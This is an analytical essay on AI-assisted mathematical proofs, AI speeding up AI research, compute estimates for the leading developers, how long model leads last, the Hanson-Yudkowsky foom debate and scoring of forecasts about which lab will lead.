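Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a conjecture about quantum computers on 6 November. David Turturean, who had recently finished studying at MIT, built the company's research system around a non-public Anthropic model, gave it the problem and checked the results. The Czech site Root.cz reports in *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* that the system found a complete proof on the third day and later improved it twice. The proof builds on work by Shachar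 Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer, and its main new step is an inequality obtained by pairing binary inputs in a particular way. The company also had the proof checked in Lean. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who proposed the conjecture, said he didn't fully understand the proof but considered it correct.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, predicts how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It concerns the zeros of a particular function, the points where the function's value is zero. In August 2026 Anthropic described a failed attempt at the hypothesis, in which an unreleased version of Claude unexpectedly made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and Claude raised that bound to 67.2%. In Yaqub's scheme this is Walpolian serendipity, a search for one thing that finds another. It happened because a failed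 program left behind a useful partial result.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. The timeline in his note runs from 6 October to 16 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026). He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, but that proof used a technique that doesn't work for whole numbers.

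Accounts differ slightly on who solved that difficulty. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge found the substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Freedom Bunker also credits Claude with the chain. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

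The first version of the proof had 17 million lines of Lean, and a written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, too long for anyone to referee in the ordinary way. But a day after the release, two independent groups said they had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean version to 76,000 lines, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

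Some forecasters had expected the hypothesis to stand until 2035. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might settle it by 2050. A sudden rise in a model's odds of success is hard for outsiders to see and can make forecasts wrong by decades.

### Access to the strongest model

One person led each of these three efforts. At least two, those on HAWK and the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, used a model that was not yet public. Alpöge works for a company whose staff use unreleased models every day. These cases suggest that access to the strongest model now matters more than team size, at least where a computer can check the answer.

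The HAWK case is the strongest evidence because the researcher needed so little specialist knowledge. Alpöge's case is weaker because he had wanted to solve the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student, and few mathematicians were better prepared to steer the search. The Physical Superintelligence case is also weaker because the company builds its own memory systems and other tools around the model, so a rival with only the model might not have matched it. The phrase "team of one" also leaves out the large staff that trained the model and the equipment it ran on.

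A count of successes also gives little information about how often such attempts succeed, because companies announce the proofs they find and seldom list the problems their models failed to solve. Anthropic described its failed attempt in August because the attempt had produced something else. If staff at AI developers try many more problems than outsiders do, they will solve more even with the same model.

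One counterexample came in July 2026, when a public model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for about 50 years. The prompt called for at least eight hours of work, but the model finished in about one, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. Anyone who could pay for the model could have done this. As with X-rays in 1895, a breakthrough had become likely to happen soon, but outsiders could not have predicted who would make it.

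The advantage of early access therefore depends on how long rivals have to wait. In the earlier example of nine teams, the leader succeeds at a rate of 4% a month and has a 33% chance of finishing first. If a new model makes a team ten times as fast, and the leader has it alone for three months before its rivals get it, the leader's chance rises to 71%.

An AI developer has such a period whenever it uses a model before releasing it, and it can share the period by giving others early access. Physical Superintelligence got early access to Fable 5.2 and announced its proof only as the model neared release. But rival developers also have strong unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses in current cryptography while testing theirs, and OpenAI had posted partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis in October, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the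 most famous math problem*.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers also use their models to build the next ones. If a better model speeds up that work, the developer with the best model could pull further ahead each year.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It sent researchers into Anthropic for 11 weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

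METR estimated that, overall, progress on well-specified tasks had doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models, so outsiders could not have seen it themselves.

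Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is hard to reconcile with progress going only twice as fast, unless they exaggerated or much of the work didn't speed up. If AI made them 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and no faster at the rest, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. Waiting for computers to finish experiments is an obvious candidate for the part that didn't speed up.

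Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would give others a roadmap for going faster. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) wrote that METR's report "is missing too much".

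In October, Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account of its own work in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which found no significant overall speed-up in its AI research. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed a person's input. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out what had gone wrong in training. An internal index of 92 benchmarks had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, up from 0.091, but this increase of about 30% was not statistically significant. Google DeepMind credited the strong results of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and investment.

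Six weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true, since Google had released newer models by then, and a 30% speed-up could be real even if a few months of data can't prove it. But the October statement, which doesn't rule out a modest effect, deserves more weight. It rests on an index and a survey of 12 senior staff, whereas the November one comes from an interview in which Kavukcuoglu was also making the case for Google's investments.

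The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave METR's findings great weight. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI now made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives the same figure.) Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI.

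Their simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 if it must match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, and a later date if it must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. These estimates are not independent, because METR's report was the largest influence on the forecast and some of the other data also came from Anthropic. If METR is wrong about Anthropic, most of the dates will shift together. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the direction is right but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

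Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It is less clear that compounding would let one developer pull away from its rivals. If two developers have the same compute and methods, and each one's speed depends only on how good its models already are, the follower passes through the same stages at the same speeds, only later. A follower six months behind today would still be six months behind in two years, however fast both have become.

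The gap in capability would still grow. If each developer's speed doubles every year, a follower six months behind starts with a gap equal to about five months of progress at the leader's initial speed. Two years later, the gap equals about twenty months of progress at that same initial speed. This is a large change for a contest that depends on how much better one model is than another, such as finding flaws in a rival's software. In a race to a fixed milestone, a six-month delay at the leader would still wipe out its advantage, as it would today.

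To increase the follower's delay, the leader needs something the follower won't have at the same stage, such as more compute or a method that stays secret. McCandlish's reason for the redactions fits this, since a published method would help rivals catch up. Anthropic's measured acceleration is larger than Google's, but the companies used different indexes and periods, so the figures are not evidence that Anthropic is pulling away. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* describes Google as narrowing the gap over the same autumn.

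## Compute and rank among AI developers

Whether Google is catching up with Anthropic depends on what counts as being ahead. AI developers compete on benchmark scores, customers, revenue and models that outsiders never see, and a developer can lead on one of these while trailing on another. Compute is easier to define but harder to observe, because most companies don't publish how much they use.

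### What "leading" can mean

The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, uses fewer benchmarks and gives each a fixed weight. In the version it published in June, a fifth of the score came from work tasks from 44 occupations, and 12% came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

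The ranking of AI labs can depend on the choice of tests. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 nearly five points ahead of any other lab's best model. Epoch AI had it only one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, as ProPakistani reported. The two scales differ, so the points aren't comparable, but only the first ranking had a clear leader. Epoch AI recalculates old scores when it adds new results, and in a later version of its data GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points.

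Artificial Analysis also revises its index, so GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 in July and 47 in September. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave Astra and Fable the same score, 53, on the September version. But Astra was the better choice for a customer who cares about price, because it cost about 40% as much per task as Fable. It also scored seven points higher on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line.

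People don't always prefer the model with the best scores. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, ran their own selection of tests for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on these tests, but the researchers still use Fable for daily work. They say this is because Anthropic has built better products around its model and because developers can raise their scores on public benchmarks by training on similar tasks.

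Ranking developers by revenue gives yet another order. By August 2026 Anthropic had annualized revenue of more than $65 billion, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Yet Moonshot, a Chinese firm, had the third-best model on Artificial Analysis's index in July.

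Public rankings also leave out models that developers have not yet released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate a delay of about 114 days for Claude Fable 5, assuming its training ended in mid-February. Public rankings therefore compare models that developers finished months earlier. They can also include models that have been withdrawn. In mid-June 2026, Fable 5 was first on Artificial Analysis's index while customers could not use it, because the US government had made Anthropic withdraw it for a few weeks.

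Of these measures, only benchmark indexes have a long public record for every major developer. They are therefore the best test of whether resources matter, though a difference of a point or two means little.

### How much compute each developer uses

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. Google and Meta own far more than their AI labs use, because they also rent chips out, rank advertisements and run other services. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute each developer uses, whoever owns it. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing a chip's rated 8-bit operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100.

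| Developer | Estimated compute, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year before. Epoch AI converted this capacity into a number of chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling at the time (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). As a check, it also made an estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, and got 1.64 million chips.

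The figure for Anthropic depends mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A company's guess about its competitor is unreliable, and this one would give Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing. Cheaper chips or a build-up late in the year could explain the difference. Amazon's data centres offer firmer evidence. One campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rented many other chips from Amazon and Google.

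Google is the hardest case because Google DeepMind shares compute with the rest of the company. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of all sold worldwide. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and some of that runs Gemini models for business customers. Google DeepMind shares the other half with services such as recommendations. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind used less than half of Google's total, and later estimated its share at 1.58 million H100-equivalents, or about a third.

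OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind in the table is therefore doubtful. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the ranges imply only about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more compute.

The totals also combine compute used for research with compute used to serve customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, whereas Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training. OpenAI had almost 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic overall, but its advantage in research compute was probably smaller.

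These figures are nearly a year old, and the totals have grown a great deal since. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. In the third quarter, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the chips that Google designs. That is more than OpenAI's entire stock of compute at the end of 2025. Google uses many of these chips and supplies others to Anthropic, so both may have gained on OpenAI.

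### Rank set beside resources

In mid-November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. By Epoch AI's estimates, these were also the three developers with the most compute. If three of the five developers in the table had been picked at random for the top places, the chance of picking these three would have been one in ten.

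The longer record supports the same conclusion. From March 2023 to June 2026, every model that led Epoch AI's index came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The index's 168 models also include many from Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

The clearest evidence that compute helps comes from models that differ in little else. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 in three sizes. In Epoch AI's data, the middle one took about 6.6 times as much computation to train as the smallest and scored 10 points higher. The largest took 4.8 times as much as the middle one and scored 3.6 points higher. The top score on the index was then rising by about 6 points a year, so the last gain equaled about seven months of progress. The extra compute clearly helped, though it helped less at the top. Google's own explanation of Gemini 4 Argon's strong results also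 suggests that compute helps.

But compute and rank matched much less closely a few months earlier. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists the six labs that had a model scoring above 50 in mid-July.

| Developer | Best score, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 |
| OpenAI | 59 |
| Moonshot AI | 57 |
| SpaceXAI | 54 |
| Z.ai | 51 |
| Meta | 51 |

Google was missing from the list, although Google DeepMind probably had more compute than any developer on it except OpenAI. SpaceXAI ranked ahead of Meta with roughly 60% of Meta's compute. Moonshot and Z.ai are Chinese companies outside Epoch AI's top five. Google's rise by November could mean that its compute took time to produce better models, but a forecaster who ranked developers by compute in July would have been badly wrong about the models then on sale.

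The compute used to train a single model is an even worse predictor of its score. Epoch AI estimates this compute as a number of arithmetic operations and labels its confidence in each estimate.

| Model | Release | Training operations | Confidence | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | Confident | 139.7 |
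| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Likely | 137.6 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Likely | 149.7 |

Grok 4 apparently used more than seven times as much computation as GPT-5 and scored three points lower, though both computation figures are speculative and either could be far off. DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than GPT-4.5 with about a hundredth of the computation. Those estimates would have to be off by a combined factor of about 100 for DeepSeek-R1 to have used as much computation as GPT-4.5.

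A strong model trained with little compute doesn't show that compute is unimportant, because the final training run is only part of the compute a developer uses. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research. A developer with plenty of compute can test many methods, then use the best one to train its released model with relatively little of it. Later models also benefit from methods that others have found. DeepSeek-V4-Pro roughly matched GPT-5 with about a seventh of the computation, but more than eight months later.

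Developers that succeed also get more compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In April it signed large new deals with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier. It then agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had built for itself. xAI, which had the least compute of the five, rented some of it to a competitor that could earn more from it. Compute therefore matched rank in November partly because customers and investors had already backed the developers with good models, which is similar to the Matthew effect in science grants.

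The evidence fits a high minimum amount of compute needed to lead better than a steady gain from each extra chip. Developers with very little compute have never led. Among the five largest, the differences in compute are modest (OpenAI had less than three times as much as SpaceXAI) and have poorly predicted which developer was ahead in a given month.

### How long leads last

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The second-longest run was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI counts 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

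The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests two explanations for this: GPT-4 was exceptional, or competition has become much fiercer. A third is that developers now release models more often. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average since late 2025, compared with every 120 days in the previous period and every 213 days in the early years. A typical stay of seven weeks is about what one would expect if the next release usually ends it.

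That release often comes from the same company, so leads are much longer when counted by company, using Epoch AI's published release dates and scores.

| Period | Company with the top model | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 29 February – 9 April 2024 | Anthropic | 40 |
| 9 April – 20 June 2024 | OpenAI | 72 |
| 20 June – 12 September 2024 | Anthropic | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 – 25 March 2025 | OpenAI | 194 |
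| 25 March – 16 April 2025 | Google | 22 |
| 16 April – 18 November 2025 | OpenAI | 216 |
| 18 November – 11 December 2025 | Google | 23 |
| From 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | 187 by 16 June 2026 |

The leading model kept changing, but the lead passed between companies only eight times. OpenAI held it for 80% of the period, Anthropic for 15% and Google for 5%.

These leads are less solid than the table suggests. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, however small. GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 with a score half a point higher, although the 90% range for each was about ten points wide. Epoch AI says that several leads would be longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a one-point lead equals less than a month of progress. The last row of the table also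 depends on the recalculation that put GPT-5.5 Pro back ahead of Claude Fable 5. On the scores that Epoch AI published in June, OpenAI's run ended after 180 days.

OpenAI's dominance has looked weaker since then. On Artificial Analysis's index, Anthropic held first place alone in July and shared it with OpenAI in September. Google led in late October with Gemini 4 Carbon, which only selected users could try, and Anthropic led again by mid-November. Some of the contrast with the table arises because the table uses a different index, but no company has recently kept a lead for as long as OpenAI did in 2025.

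### How rivals catch up

OpenAI's o1 is the best-documented case of a new method spreading. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, and a smaller model, o1-mini. They were the first widely used reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose from 130.0 to 136.6 that day, about as much as it had been rising each year.

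On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. It scored 139.7, more than either of OpenAI's September models. It did not take the lead, because the full o1, which OpenAI had released in December, scored 142.7.

DeepSeek could move fast partly because the idea was already public. According to Cloutier and colleagues, every major lab was publishing research on related methods by mid-2024, and OpenAI's papers had pointed in that direction. o1 then proved that the approach worked on a large scale, so developers deciding whether to use their compute for reasoning no longer had to worry that the premise was wrong.

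The extra step also took little compute for anyone who already had a good model. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it had released in December. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train and R1 took 3.5 × 10^24 in total, so teaching the model to reason added only about 6%. The score rose by 6.7 points. But DeepSeek needed V3 first, and few companies could have trained it.

DeepSeek then made the method even easier to copy. It released R1 for anyone to run, along with smaller models, based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, that it had trained on R1's answers. Training one model on another's output, called distillation, lets a developer pass on an ability without repeating the work that produced it. A leader that sells access to its model can't easily stop rivals from distilling it, because customers see its answers.

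DeepSeek's R1 shows that a follower can get close with much less compute, though not that compute no longer matters, as is sometimes claimed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 98 days after o1's release. In April 2026, DeepSeek's V4-Pro was more than 11 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released a day earlier.

Cloutier and colleagues compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They conclude that the time open-weight models take to catch up halves with each generation. On their tests, an updated R1 caught up with o1-preview after 8.5 months, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 later passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Three generations are limited evidence for such a trend, and the result depends on which closed model is used as the starting point. Starting from OpenAI's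 GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, the latest catch-up took six months.

Estimates of how far behind the open-weight models are today vary even more:

- In cybersecurity, Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was where the best closed models had been 6–7 months earlier.
- On Epoch AI's general index, GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 in June 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.4 seven months before.
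- On Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3 scored higher in mid-July than every model released before Claude Fable 5, which had come out only 37 days earlier.

The last of these probably understates the gap. By September GPT-6 Astra was six points above GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been two points above Kimi K3, so the gap had probably widened again. Cloutier and colleagues expect such cycles, in which a closed developer jumps ahead with a new method and the others gradually reproduce it.

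All these lags run from one release to another, so they leave out the time a developer keeps a finished model to itself. If Anthropic did have the model behind Fable 5 for nearly four months before selling it, an open-weight model that trails the public leaders by six or seven months trails the best existing model by closer to ten.

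## Predicting which AI developer will lead

Since February 2024, no company has held first place on Epoch AI's index for much longer than seven months. Anyone who expects this to continue is assuming that no developer will find an idea so valuable and hard to copy that the others can't catch up, an assumption people were already debating before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

### A few large insights or many small ones

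In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for months over whether one AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another so quickly that it overtakes whole industries. They debated live in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. "Foom" means a sudden, enormous rise in one AI system's abilities.

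Yudkowsky expected an AI that could do AI research to improve itself, with each version better at research than the last. He thought this rise would take weeks or hours rather than years. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he thought the project that made these gains would keep them, because AI programs differed so much that one could hardly use parts of another. He also thought ideas mattered much more than compute, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as clever as a person's.

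*Debating Yudkowsky*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, sets out what would have to be true for one team's AI to outpace everyone else. There must be large undiscovered insights into thinking in general, not just into particular tasks. One team must find such an insight and build an AI around it. That AI must then find the next insight faster than all the other teams together, even though those teams share their results. It must keep doing this until it can learn useful facts about the world faster than everyone else combined.

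Yudkowsky noted that people and chimpanzees are close relatives, yet people dominate chimpanzees completely and no chimpanzee can do science. He inferred that a change in brain design had made a huge difference. Hanson attributed the gap to culture, which lets people build on one another's discoveries. He also cited research on innovation, which he said finds most of the value in many small improvements, and argued that most successes in AI had come when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods more vigorously.

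In 2014 Hanson asked on Overcoming Bias why one small project should gain so much more than the rest of the world from better software that makes it easier to write more software. He compared people who expect this to someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and involves iron, and pictures a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

Hanson accepted that a single product can improve in big jumps. Scherer's data, in which a tenth of inventions earned most of the profits, are consistent with this. But a country makes so many products that the jumps even out, and Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that an AI able to do most of the work in an economy would need a country's range of skills. He therefore expected many teams to build it together, with none far ahead. His prediction depends on whether a general AI model improves more like an economy than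 like a single product.

The argument resumed in October 2017 over AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind. It learned the board game Go without studying any human games, and after three days of playing against itself it was better than any person. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side because centuries of human knowledge about Go had proved unnecessary and one lab had built the program without parts from a wide market of suppliers. He also noted that in about two years Go programs had gone from not coming close to beating a professional to far surpassing them all. Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was a powerful, simple tool for a narrow job, like the programs that sort lists, and that finding one more such tool was little evidence that a few of them would be enough for everything.

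Later progress surprised both men. Today's language models use one fairly simple design for thousands of tasks, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and several companies have them.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews their predictions about fifteen years after the debate began. It sides with Yudkowsky on Cyc, a hand-built database of facts that Hanson thought promising, and on whether AI would arrive before computer copies of human brains. It credits Hanson with correctly predicting that AI designs would converge, that improvements to one system would help others, and that compute would matter a great deal. It concludes that Hanson did a little better overall, though this depends on how one weighs the topics. The three points Hanson got right matter most for predicting who will lead, because they determine how long a lead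 lasts.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, which now looks far too long. Yudkowsky underestimated how much an organisation's size would matter. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* criticises his apparent belief that an organisation as small as his own institute could beat Google or the US Department of Defense. Every model that has led Epoch AI's index has come from a company with a great deal of compute.

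### Large insights that spread

The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the design behind nearly all of today's language models. It is a good test of the argument because almost everyone agrees it was a large insight. The LSTM, the design it replaced, reads text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once. This suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, so a transformer can use far more compute.

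Google did not keep the advantage. Its co-founder Sergey Brin, quoted in Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*, said the company "for sure messed up" by investing too little after the transformer paper. He said it was also too scared to give people a chatbot that might say dumb things, and "OpenAI ran with it". Brin was speaking years later, but the outcome isn't in doubt. Fortune (2025) recalled that analysts, and even Google's former chief executive, had been declaring Google behind ever since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022. A forecaster in 2017 who knew how important the transformer would become would probably have wrongly picked Google to lead in 2023.

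Reasoning models are the other obvious candidate for a large insight. Hanson had asked for data on how unevenly software improves, and Epoch AI's record of top scores is a rough version. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the top score rose by 36.3 points in 17 steps. Two of those steps, the first reasoning models in September 2024 and the full o1 that December, account for 12.7 points, or 35% of the rise. The other 15 averaged 1.6 points each. So one idea produced about a third of the rise, although each release combines many changes, and even the two big steps may contain several smaller ideas.

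Progress also sped up, with Epoch AI's trend line for record-setting models rising by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. When the first reasoning models came out, their line was already 4.7 points above the old one, a gap that would have taken nearly nine months to cover at the old pace.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this acceleration was real. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each of four measures of ability, then checked how well each curve predicted later data, mainly over the next six months. Progress had clearly sped up on three measures, and a pair of separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best overall. The fourth measure, built from a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts at a program and no outside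 tools.

This is good evidence of a faster pace, at least in programming and mathematics, which make up most of the three measures that sped up. It is weaker evidence that one insight caused the change, because over the same few months developers also began using more compute to run their models and more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, with the pace rising from about 8 points a year to 15.

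Whatever the cause, the faster pace was not limited to OpenAI. DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic all released reasoning models within 165 days of o1-preview's release.

### Ideas that need compute

A large insight could still favour whoever has the most compute. Researchers often measure the gain from a new method by how many times as much compute the old method would need to match it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that for some of the most important methods, this gain depends on the size of the training run.

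Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new method gives a 1.5-fold gain in a small run and a tenfold gain in a run a thousand times larger. A small laboratory that tests the method will see a modest improvement and may drop it, while a large developer that tries it at full scale will see the tenfold gain. The method also becomes more valuable as compute grows, even if no one has a new idea. Compute budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year, so some of what looks like a steady flow of inventions may be a few old ones producing larger gains at larger scale.

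The study attributes most of the gain from better methods between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that work this way. The first was the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and the second was DeepMind's finding, published with its Chinchilla model, that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. The researchers extrapolated this result beyond the runs they tested, and the size of any gain depends heavily on which old method they compare with. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which examines a selection of methods individually, also reports that the most valuable ones tend to need a lot of compute, although some useful ones don't.

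Two ideas account for most of six years' gains, so progress was lumpy, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. But a small project without much compute would have gained little from either idea. Ideas like these widen the gap between developers with a lot of compute and everyone else. They separate the large developers from one another much less, provided that all of them learn about the ideas.

That condition held for transformers and Chinchilla because Google and DeepMind published both, but it may not hold for the next breakthrough. Anthropic already withholds from its rivals details of how it speeds up its research, and outsiders would find it hard even to notice a secret method that only helps at large scale.

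### Scoring the forecasts

If large ideas spread within months, it should be hard to predict who will be ahead a year from now. People have been betting on that question, so their forecasts can be checked.

On Polymarket, a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents implies a 36% chance. Its contracts on the best AI model use the text leaderboard of Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Google was first at the end of 2025. A week into January of that year, according to *What organization will top the LLM leaderboards on LMArena at end of 2025?* (2025), traders had given it a 36% chance, compared with 33% for OpenAI, 12% for xAI and 10% for Anthropic.

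The Brier score measures how good such a forecast was. For each company, take the probability it received, subtract 1 if it won or 0 if it lost, and square the result. The score is the sum:

(0.36 − 1)² + 0.33² + 0.12² + 0.10² ≈ 0.54

A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast that puts all the probability on a losing company scores 2. An even split among the four companies would have scored 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, so the traders did better.

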